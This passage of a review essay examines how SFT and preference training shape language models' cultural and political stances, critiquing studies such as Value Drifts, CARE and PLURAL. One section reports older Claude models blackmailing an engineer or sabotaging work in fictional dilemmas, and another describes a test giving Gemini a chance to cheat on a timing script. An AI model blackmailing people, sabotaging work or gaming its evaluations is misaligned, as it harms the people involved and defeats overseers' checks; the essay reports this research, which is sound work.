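Several researchers have changed their methods in ways that address part of this criticism. The Community Alignment survey avoids the format problem by letting models reply freely to ordinary requests, which is also closer to how people use them. The results therefore depend on the judge, which agreed with the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) takes an intermediate approach and turns the map's ten questions into scenarios.

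Daryani and colleagues asked models for percentages instead of one answer, because a single choice can't represent a divided population. They asked each question ten times and averaged the results, which reduces random variation but not the effect of wording, since they used the same instructions throughout. They rely on an earlier study of wording by Liu and others, who found correlations above 0.96 between the percentages that models gave under original and altered prompts. These correlations suggest that the pattern of answers is stable, but they could stay high even if a new wording shifted every answer in the same direction. Nguyen and Ahmad found a shift of this kind, with both friendly and combative tones tending to push models towards self-expression and secular values. Johnson deals with wording more directly by averaging over paraphrases and correcting for the model's bias towards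 particular answer words.

The better results for country prompts in 2026 don't refute Khan and colleagues' 2025 findings. The models are newer, and Daryani and colleagues combined ten questions into two coordinates, so errors on individual questions could cancel out. Khan and colleagues compared answers question by question, which is much harder. They also caution against reading their work as proof that such tests are fundamentally invalid.

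The lean towards self-expression appears in free replies, in direct survey answers and, for three of four recent models, in predictions about named countries. These methods have different weaknesses, so the lean is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them. The evidence doesn't support finer claims, such as that one model's values are closer to Sweden's than another's.

### Why a finished model can't reveal the cause

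Researchers have offered several explanations for the lean. Tao and others attribute it to the text that models learn from. Czolgowski and Iyasele point to the backgrounds of the people who judge answers for RLHF. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect the test, which has ten questions in English. None of these studies can distinguish between the explanations, because each tested only fully trained models.

The success of country prompts shows that models know more than Western opinion. A model that can predict how people in Jordan answer has learned something about Jordan, so ignorance alone can't explain why its ordinary answers lean Western. The lean could have arisen at any stage of training, and finding out which requires testing one model before and after each stage.

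## Experiments on when a model's values are set

To find out when a model acquires its stances, researchers save copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and ask each one the same questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this during both SFT and preference training, starting from four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers took their 550 questions from people's conversations in the PRISM dataset, with 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion, religion and the death penalty. At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities across each topic's answers. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with 92% of GPT-4o's labels.

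### What models pick up from example answers

SFT changed the models' stances early in training, often by a lot. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. The share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was already close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When they fine-tuned the same base model on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, the share of neutral answers rose by only 1 point and the share of supportive ones by 15.

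The difference matches the content of the two datasets. Of the examples related to the 11 topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions, so a model that learns neutrality from WildChat may mostly be learning to refuse.

Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, but GPT-3.5 had gone through preference training, and SFT may have passed on the resulting refusals, as it may pass on sycophancy.

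### Preference data with little difference in values

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. They conclude that this training changed the models' stances little or not at all, but that conclusion is a bit too strong. The table gives their results for UltraFeedback on three topics.

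| Change in supportive answers, in percentage points | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Action on climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Most of these shifts are small compared with the largest ones from SFT, but a 27-point shift isn't negligible. DPO's small numbers also understate how much the answers changed. DPO reduced neutral answers by 10 to 13 points on each topic, and on immigration and climate change, opposing answers rose by nearly as much.

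To explain why the stances changed so little, Bhatia and colleagues compared the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. In most pairs, the two answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. They call the difference in the values the two answers express the value gap. If a labeller picks the warmer of two secular condolences, the pair has no value gap on religion, and the model learns about warmth from it.

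In theory, even a few pairs with a value gap could have a large effect. Suppose that in 960 of 1,000 pairs both condolences are secular, and in the other 40 a secular one is paired with a religious one and preferred 22 times. The only evidence about religion is then a 55% win rate for secular answers. With a β of 0.05, the best policy can still give 98% secular answers, as before. In practice, the signal is weak because these pairs make up only 4% of the data and a 22 to 18 split could easily arise by chance. The model will mostly learn whatever distinguishes the preferred answers in the other 960 pairs.

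### Training on opposed answers

To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had a Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting the position in question and one opposing it. They made two versions of the data, one in which the supporting answer was always the chosen one and one in which the opposing answer always was. The table shows the results for the smallest Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

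| Change in answers with the chosen stance, in percentage points | PPO, support | PPO, oppose | DPO, support | DPO, oppose | SimPO, support | SimPO, oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −1 | +1 | +84 | +90 | +43 | 0 |
| Immigration | 0 | +8 | +53 | +46 | +15 | +2 |
| Death penalty | 0 | +14 | +30 | +81 | −1 | −1 |
| Religion | +1 | +5 | +43 | +38 | +9 | 0 |

With these data, DPO changed the model's stances greatly, though it didn't work on every topic. The share of answers that opposed abortion rose by 90 points, from at most 10% to at least 90%. But when the chosen answers supported racism, the model's support for it fell by 7 points.

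Bhatia and colleagues write that DPO moves a model only partway towards a stance it rarely took before. Their example is immigration, where they label a figure of 0.46 as support, but their full results show that 0.46 is the rise in opposing answers. DPO made a rare stance dominant on abortion and the death penalty, which also contradicts the general claim.

They also say that a smaller β keeps a DPO model closer to the reference model. But a smaller β moves the policy that DPO aims for further from the reference model, and they found the same effect for PPO. A smaller β could still keep a DPO model closer in a short training run, because β also scales the size of each update. But a developer who lowered β to protect a model's existing stances might well change them more.

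The algorithm itself may not explain why DPO moved the model so much further than PPO or SimPO. The researchers used the settings earlier work recommended for each method, and DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 20 times that of the other two. PPO also had a smaller β than DPO (0.05 against 0.1), so the KL penalty alone can't easily explain PPO's small shifts. The same caution applies to the comparison between stages, since SFT's learning rate was 40 times PPO's.

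PPO's stability also seems to depend on the starting model. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO training towards opposition raised opposing answers by 37 points on immigration and 50 on religion, and it moved the model further than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics. One possible reason is that PPO trains a model only on answers it generates, and a model that has learned from WildChat to stay neutral seldom generates an opposing answer for the reward model to score highly. However, the paper reports identical shifts, to two decimal places on every topic, for a Llama model and a Qwen model trained this way. This is probably a copying error, so at least one set of results is unreliable.

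### Gemini with and without the later stages

The models in *Value Drifts* are small, and each learned from a single SFT dataset. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported a related result for two production models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team ran SFT on the pretrained versions with Gemini's usual mixture of examples, then compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

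The team tested the models on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, and harmless requests that looked harmful. The models also had to speed up a program whose running time was measured by a script they weren't allowed to edit, which gave them an opportunity to cheat. The team then ran the models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts and had a language model look for undesirable behaviour. The SFT-only and released versions scored similarly throughout, which the team hadn't expected.

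The team doesn't extend the claim to other model families and warns that future Gemini versions may differ. They also describe the post as an informal update and say many of the problems the automatic judge flagged in user prompts were probably false alarms.

The comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because both versions share both stages. It shows that Google's reinforcement learning didn't change these behaviours much, not that reinforcement learning couldn't. The SFT examples, like WildChat's, may also carry over an earlier model's preference training. And the tests concern safety, where a developer wants one consistent behaviour, so they provide little evidence about religion or family life.

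### When a trained view crowds out its opposite

Dierking and colleagues directly studied cultural values, and trained models on data that were as one-sided as possible. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible answers. The questions cover six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to describe differences between national cultures. One dimension concerns authority, and a question on it might be whether someone who disagrees with a team leader should argue the point or defer to the leader's experience.

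For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, making 12 copies in all. They used SFT for GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO for GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF for Llama 3.1. They left questions about work and family out of training to see whether a view learned on other topics would carry over to them.

They then gave each model three tests. The first recorded which answer the model chose by default, when the prompt mentioned no particular view. The second measured steerability, here the share of questions on which the model followed instructions to answer from each of the two poles in turn. The third measured recognition, the share of questions on which the model could tell which answer expressed which pole. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the 12 copies. The last column shows the effect of a remedy, extra training on recognition questions alone.

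| Test | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained view by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both views when asked | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both views | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The trained view also became the default on 99% of the questions about work and family. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse. A narrow default can be useful when a model knows nothing about the user, as long as the user can override it. But after one-sided SFT, the Llama model chose the trained answer almost regardless of its instructions.

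A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits the requested view, or because it can tell but picks the other answer anyway. On most of the questions where steering failed, recognition had failed too. Recognition training then restored both abilities and mostly left the default view in place, although in one of the 12 copies the trained view fell to 35% of default answers. This doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the loss of steerability, because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording and some of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks.

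### How much pressure it takes

With DPO, the trained view became the model's default almost completely at every β that Dierking and colleagues tried. But steerability depended heavily on β, staying above 80% at a β of 2 and falling below 25% at 0.05. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so 0.05 here is 20 in their paper.) A developer can therefore give a model a firm default without making it much worse at taking the other side, provided the KL penalty is strong enough.

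With RLHF, the default itself depended on β. When all the labels favoured the trained view, the model chose it on 52% of questions at a β of 0.2, 69% at 0.05 and 90% at 0.02.

The researchers also reversed some labels to simulate disagreement among raters. With a quarter of the labels reversed and a small β of 0.001, the trained view reached 93%, about the same as with unanimous labels. With 45% reversed, it reached 70%. This fits the prediction that RLHF enlarges majorities, but the effect sizes don't carry over to other projects. A 55/45 split should produce a reward gap of about 0.20, but these reward models were trained on at most 254 pairs, once each, and typically learned a gap of 0.01 or less.

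Many of the RLHF models also gave most of their probability to something other than the two answer letters, so their percentages show only which letter was more likely, not what the models would normally have written.

The losses were much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A language-model judge rated each free answer on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. One-sided SFT moved Llama's default from 4.0 to 6.1 towards the trained view, so the new default carried over to ordinary prose. When asked for the opposite view, the model still leaned towards that requested view, but its average score fell from 6.3 before training to 5.1. For example, a model that always picks the secular option might still write a passable religious condolence on request.

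Dierking and colleagues ran each configuration once, and limit their claims about culture to CDEval, whose questions GPT-4 wrote and students reviewed. They also repeated the SFT experiment with American survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. Before this training, the Llama model gave the liberal answer 82% of the time and followed both sides on only 46% of questions. One-sided training lowered this steerability to 31%, and recognition training raised it to 66%. A model may therefore have more room to improve on real political disagreements than on invented everyday ones.

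### Opinions about and from different countries

These experiments suggest that preference training can change a model's values a great deal, but only when chosen and rejected answers express different values. DPO on UltraFeedback hardly raised support for immigration, but it raised support by 53 points when every pair contrasted two stances. In Dierking and colleagues' data, every pair contrasted two values, and the models' defaults moved accordingly. If so, finished models' lean towards Western opinion should mostly arise before preference training, unless the preference data happen to contrast Western views with others.

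An earlier study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), offers a partial test. It examined nine models with 7 billion parameters, including four chat models and their base models. The researchers measured how closely each model's spread of answers to 245 international survey questions matched the spread of people's answers in each of seven countries.

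Chat training increased the models' agreement with Americans relative to people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. The base version of Llama 2 matched Americans 0.3 points better than Jordanians on a 100-point scale, and the chat version 4.5 points better. For China, the difference grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base model matched Nigerians 2.5 points better than Americans, but the chat version matched Americans 3.5 points better. Agreement with Americans relative to Germans and Australians didn't change significantly.

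These figures compare the base model with the finished one, and Meta never released the SFT version of Llama 2, so outsiders can't tell which stage caused the shift. Two of the other chat models, Tülu 2 and Zephyr, were preference-trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which Bhatia and colleagues later found little value gap. SFT is therefore the more likely cause for those two, though this is inferred from a different experiment.

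Ryan and colleagues measured the effects of SFT and preference training separately in a test of dialect, in which a model read the transcript of a guessing game and had to name the secret word. SFT on a Mistral model raised accuracy by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Preference training changed the results much less. The test measures comprehension, not values, but it shows that SFT can help some groups much more than others.

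Ryan and colleagues' most informative result for the value-gap explanation concerns Starling, a chat model whose developers also released the reward model used to train it. They collected 554 questions from Reddit that ask for an opinion about countries, such as which has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with that of American adults in a 2017 Gallup poll, over the countries in both.

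The chat model's ranking of countries, based on the probability it assigned to each answer, had little in common with the reward model's and closely resembled the Mistral base model's. Ryan and colleagues conclude that if such questions don't come up in preference training, the reward model can't influence the answers.

A value gap in the rewards therefore has an effect only if the training prompts also draw out answers that differ in the relevant way. Values that reward models inherit from their base models may have no effect on subjects the prompts never touch. There are other possible explanations for the Starling result. Starling's developers used PPO, which also moved stances very little in most of Bhatia and colleagues' tests. The probability of a sentence also depends partly on how common a country's name is, which could hide a modest change of opinion.

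### Training that stays narrow

In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, a view learned on some topics spread to others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem, in which training on good conduct did not fully carry over to a new setting. In fictional dilemmas, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged someone's work to reach a goal. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's RLHF data on good conduct was ordinary chat, without the software tools the models could use in these dilemmas. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the models had fallen back on what they had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

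Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted the temptation in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples by the score of the reward model used in RLHF worked even less well, and Kutasov and colleagues believe its scores were unreliable in such situations. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%.

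Training on near-copies of the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Training on a different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, reduced misbehaviour on the test equally, using about 1/28 of the text, and also led to better results on an audit. Rewriting the assistant's answers in this dataset to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude was essential, because the rate of bad behaviour was 19% without it.

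These results are compatible with Dierking and colleagues', because "new topics" means different things in the two cases. Dierking and colleagues' questions about work and family had the same two-option form as the training questions and involved the same values, while Anthropic's audits covered quite different situations. Even in Dierking and colleagues' study, the effects weakened when the form changed from multiple choice to free text. A developer who trains a model on survey questions about religion may therefore see a large change in its survey answers but a much smaller change in the condolences it writes.

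The value-gap explanation covers only preference training, so it doesn't apply to most of Anthropic's experiments, which used SFT and therefore had no rejected answers. It also doesn't predict how far any change will spread. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that training on reasons has broader effects than training on correct choices alone. They also improved behaviour without changing the example conversations used in SFT, by first training the base model on documents about the constitution and stories of AI behaving well. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

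That kind of training can also change what a model learns in later stages. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended behaviour, after pretraining but before any chat training. Two models that then received identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had described. The stances a model learns from a set of example answers may therefore depend on the base model as well as on the examples. Bhatia and colleagues left the influence of pretraining for later work.

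## Trials of training for more than one culture

A preference pair can teach a model only the values on which its two answers differ. Researchers have tried to overcome this limit by changing the answers, the source of the preferences or the training objective, or by steering a trained model without retraining it.

### More varied answers to choose from

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, researchers at Meta tested whether ordinary preference data could teach a model common values. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and made three datasets. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B wrote each candidate answer independently. The second kept PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. For the third, the researchers asked Llama in a single request for four answers that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer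 in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

A GPT-4o judge then picked the answer that better fitted a chosen value, such as traditional values. The researchers tuned two Llama models on these choices with SFT, DPO and GRPO, and the judge compared the tuned models with the originals. With the first two datasets, the tuned models won only about half the time, as would be expected if tuning had no effect. With the third, they won about 70–90% of the time.

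The request for varied answers didn't name any particular values. Even so, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%. Asking one model for variety worked much better than collecting independent answers from 21 models.

The same judge chose the winning answers and scored the tuned models. This is fair for comparing the datasets, since the judge's errors affect all three, but it doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the new answers. The researchers also trained each model towards one value at a time, so their results show that a model can learn from varied answers, but not that one model can serve people who disagree. A religious condolence in such a set is also only Llama's approximation of what a religious person wants.

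The team then used the method to collect *Community Alignment*, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons. About two-thirds of the comparisons in *Community Alignment* are in languages other than English. For the first message of each conversation, people chose among three deliberately varied answers and Llama's default answer, and they continued for two to four turns.

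At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see directly how opinions on them differ. People explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which may help distinguish a preference for a value from a preference for, say, a shorter answer. The median participant made 67 comparisons, enough to study individual tastes. The main cost is labour, at $28 to $90 an hour.

### Judgements from native speakers

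In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) used native speakers as judges instead. They collected 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and had the native speakers rate nine models' answers from 1 to 10. They then paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question and trained four small models on these pairs with DPO. The table shows the models' average scores before and after training. GPT-4o gave the scores, out of 10, by comparing each answer with one from a person.

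| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

The largest gain was 29%, for Llama in Chinese. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training strengthens models that already have knowledge of a culture but does little for weak ones. Mistral's results fit this conclusion, but Llama started almost as low as Mistral in Chinese and gained more than any other model in all three languages.

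The evidence is clearer that preference training can't replace knowledge. Versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with extra pretraining and instruction tuning in Japanese scored one to three points higher than the originals, and preference training with CARE then added only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

Some of the benefit also came from preference training in general. In Arabic, training on a translation of UltraFeedback, which is not specific to Arab culture, raised Llama's score as much as CARE did and gave Gemma most of the same gain. In Chinese, CARE was clearly better for both models.

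The main objection to CARE is that it provides little evidence about disagreement among native speakers. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers supplied the main ratings, and other native speakers who rated a sample of the same answers largely agreed with them. Many of the questions concern customs, proverbs or well-known people and places, where one answer is better informed than another. A model can learn from native speakers what people say at a Japanese funeral without learning whether a particular mourner wants to hear it.

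### What changes when the raters change

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. When several people rated the same answer, they disagreed about 85% of the time.

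Some ratings differed by gender and race. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These figures come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not how far apart the ratings were on the scale.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven models separately on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. The choice of raters therefore affects the model, though the effects here were modest.

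The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings had a larger effect.

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity score after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that developers should preserve it. The table only partly supports this, because averaging removes the disagreement from the data but worked almost as well as keeping every rating. An average preserves how strongly people felt, which a majority vote can lose, and this may explain most of the difference. The full-agreement dataset must also have been small, since raters disagreed on most answers.

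The study also relied on a single judge, GPT-4o mini, to score the trained models for toxicity, and counted lower scores as better. But the men and women in the experiment disagreed from the start about what is toxic, and a single judge applies one standard instead of representing both views. The study is good evidence that rater choice and data handling matter, but not that keeping every rating makes a model fairer to the raters.

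### Preferences built from surveys

Recruiting enough raters in dozens of countries is slow and expensive. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead generated preference pairs from existing survey answers. These came from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which together have 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. The first release contains about 500,000 pairs, based on 100 people from each of 20 of these countries.

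A language model receives one respondent's age, sex and other details, along with their answers to a group of related questions. It writes an everyday request that raises the same issue, an answer this person would probably prefer, and a plausible contrasting answer. A second step expands both answers to normal chatbot length. To make the two answers in each pair differ widely in values, the researchers kept only questions about what people ought to do and left out those about habits or facts.

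Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They compared the models with GLOBE, a different study of culture based on about 17,300 middle managers. The average distance from a country's GLOBE profile fell by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with the other three countries in between. Telling the original model the user's country reduced the distance by only 1.4–6.3%. In a matched test for India, preference pairs based on real survey answers reduced it by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for pairs generated from invented personas.

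Evaluators in India and Japan also noticed the difference, choosing the trained model's answer as more typical of their country's values a little over 70% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be due to chance. The comparison used the 36 prompts on which the two models' scores differed most, so the difference in ordinary use is probably smaller. Evaluators judged what was typical of their country, not what they wanted for themselves.

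In the same tests, DPO on *Community Alignment* brought the model moderately closer to India's profile but not to Brazil's. This isn't necessarily a fault in the dataset. Meta's earlier survey of everyday requests found wide variation within each country but little difference between country averages, so such data may be much better for serving individuals than for matching a national profile.

PLURAL's most serious weakness is that its five trained models remained very similar, retaining only about 18% of the variation between the real country profiles. Much of the measured gain may therefore come from a shift that suits all five countries, such as a move away from Llama's usual individualism, and only part from learning what distinguishes Japan from Zimbabwe.

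Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, question whether surveys and preference pairs measure values well enough to train models for more than one culture. They asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to complete value questionnaires, then respond to realistic situations and state which values took priority. The questionnaires predicted these priorities only weakly, and the priorities could reverse from one topic to another. For example, someone may value tradition in general but put a relative's independence first when the relative is ill.

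Preference pairs may not show which values a person holds, because the person may choose an answer for its clarity or tone. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend asking people directly which values should take priority in a given situation, though this takes more of each participant's time. They let participants respond only to situations they considered culturally important and distinctive, so their data probably overstate how often culture matters in ordinary requests.

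### Setting how often each view appears

Even with better data, training can turn a small majority into a large one. Max-min training is meant to prevent this by improving the result for the worst-off group, but it needs a separate reward model for each group, which is hard in practice because members of a group often disagree. Among Ali and colleagues' raters, agreement about toxicity within each political, ethnic or gender group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model for conservatives, for example, would average over their disagreements, so max-min training would not protect the dissenters within the group.

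Dierking and colleagues turn their proposal to set each view's share in advance into a training method, stance-distribution matching. Let $p_\pi$ be the shares of the different views in the policy's answers and $q$ the target shares. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, q).$$

The first two terms are the usual RLHF objective, and λ sets the strength of the new penalty. (The paper writes both strengths as inverses.) For a given prompt, the best policy gives each view a share proportional to

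$$p_{\text{RLHF}}^{\,\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\; q^{\,\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)},$$

where $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the share that ordinary RLHF would give it.

In the earlier case, 55% of labellers prefer the secular condolence and β is 0.1, so RLHF gives that answer 88% of the time. With an even target, the figure falls to 73% when λ is 0.1 and to about 55% when λ is 1. With λ at 1, weakening the KL penalty further hardly changes the result, whereas under ordinary RLHF the secular answer's share would approach 100%. Splitting one answer into several paraphrases with the same view and reward also leaves each view's share unchanged.

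During training, a language model checks whether a prompt raises the chosen issue. If it does, a judge rates each of the policy's answers on a scale from 1 to 7 that runs from one view to its opposite. An answer gets a bonus if its rating has appeared less often than its target frequency in recent samples, and a penalty if it has appeared more often. For example, if a rating should appear 25% of the time but has appeared 50% of the time, the penalty for each answer with that rating is λ log 2, or about 0.69λ.

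Dierking and colleagues reported two runs that each rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set target shares on another. In the first run, the rewarded view rose from 43% to 97% of default answers, while the KL divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the divergence fell proportionally less, from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because the reward and the target pushed some answers in opposite directions. The method can therefore control one value while training strongly rewards one side of another, although it fell well short of the target in the second run.

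The training pools answers from many prompts, because estimating the shares for each prompt separately would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet an even target by always giving secular condolences and always giving religious advice about marriage. Both targets also gave no weight to balanced answers. Such a target would discourage the mixed reply to the grieving user, which may be the reply most people could accept. The method also depends on a judge to measure the shares.

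### Steering a model without retraining it

Retraining a model for every country takes data and computing power that many communities lack. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCA, a method that leaves the model unchanged and uses a panel of personas. For each country, four prompts based on World Values Survey data describe a young person, a middle-aged person, an older person and the country as a whole. The model answers a question under each prompt, and DISCA combines its scores for the possible answers. DISCA then pulls the result towards the average of its earlier decisions for that country.

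The test of DISCA used dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one of two groups, and compared the models' choices with those of people in 20 countries. DISCA brought six of seven models 10–24% closer to people's choices, and the seventh 3% closer. With the model Phi-4, a prompt describing the country's values made almost no difference, while DISCA brought its choices 24% closer.

However, most of that gain may have little to do with the country. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model another country's personas, the distance rose by at most 0.003, compared with a total improvement of at least 0.06. The distance rose more for a 14-billion-parameter version, by about 0.02 with the most distant country's profile. Less extreme choices score better on this measure, and averaging several personas makes choices less extreme whichever country the personas come from.

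The method's most elaborate step, a search for adjustments that no persona strongly opposes, slightly worsened the average result for all seven models. Most of the improvement came from the simple average of personas and the running average for the country. However, the running average makes each answer depend on which questions came before it.

DISCA requires no training but needs more computation for every answer. It runs five prompts in two answer orders, so each question takes ten evaluations instead of one. It also needs the model's scores for a fixed set of answers, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. Dao-Sy and colleagues compared it with other methods that need no training, so their main results don't show whether it could replace retraining on data such as PLURAL. On two other cultural tests, naming the country or averaging the personas worked better than DISCA.

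### Closer fit, less variety

A model's answers can move closer to a country's survey answers while reflecting less of the variation between people. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They asked each model to answer as particular people, described by country, age, education and other details. They measured alignment by how closely the answers matched those of the real respondents, and diversity by how much the answers differed between people from different countries.

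Alignment rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. The models' diversity scores fell from a range of 17.5 to 31.2 to below 11, while the real respondents scored 37.9. Gemma 2's score fell as low as 0.5 when Zhang and colleagues left the United States and Australia out of the training data, so it gave nearly identical answers whoever it was meant to represent.

The models had mostly learned to give the most common answer. On one question about attending religious services, 39% of people chose the most popular of the seven options, and the fine-tuned models chose it far more often. This raises the alignment score, because always giving the most common answer matches more people than reproducing the real split. A developer who selects models by this score will tend to pick models that leave out minority views.

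Zhang and colleagues used SFT, so their experiment doesn't show what preference training would do. PLURAL suggests that it could preserve less variety, since models trained with DPO kept 18% of the variation between countries, while models trained with SFT kept 30%. The two studies measure variety differently, but both found that models matched their targets better while remaining much more alike than people are. A developer who reports only the better fit could easily miss this lack of variety.

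### When local values conflict with rights

Matching a culture more closely may be harmful when the cultural difference concerns how people should treat one another. If a survey respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, or that bribery is justifiable, PLURAL's pipeline generates answers that defend that view. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't impose their own values on the data, and they leave others to decide how to handle such cases. Their trained models hardly changed on gender equality, possibly because the original model's safety training already favored one side and limited the change.

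Supporters of adaptation can argue that someone always chooses a model's values, and that developers who filter out objectionable views impose their own on people who never agreed to them. Ali and colleagues cite the criticism that AI safety reflects a narrow demographic group and lacks legitimacy. People also disagree about what rights require, so a principle that a model treats as universal may partly be a custom of its developers' country. A model that keeps returning to that custom can make other people's writing more Western, a harm Agarwal and colleagues wanted to reduce.

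The case for limits is that rights exist to protect individuals from majorities, so a survey of the majority can't settle whether those rights apply. "Local values" in these studies usually means a national average, and the women that average would exclude from work belong to the same culture. Dao-Sy and colleagues warn that matching a population's stated preferences doesn't show that those preferences should govern a decision. They oppose using their method for decisions about individuals in areas such as hiring and health care, or inferring anyone's values from their nationality.

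How far a model should adapt to a user's culture depends largely on who bears the consequences. A religious condolence for someone who wants one harms no one else, so even firm defenders of universal rights have little reason to object. But when a manager asks whether to prefer male applicants, the answer could affect people who have no say in the conversation. A model can tell that manager what most people in the country believe without recommending that he act on it.

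Family advice is harder. Suppose a woman asks whether to accept a marriage her parents have arranged, in a country where most people think children should obey. An answer that follows the majority view may go against what she wants, while one that urges her to refuse may ignore how much her family matters to her. A model would serve her better by asking what she wants than by inferring it from her country, but she may still want advice on how much weight to give her parents' wishes.
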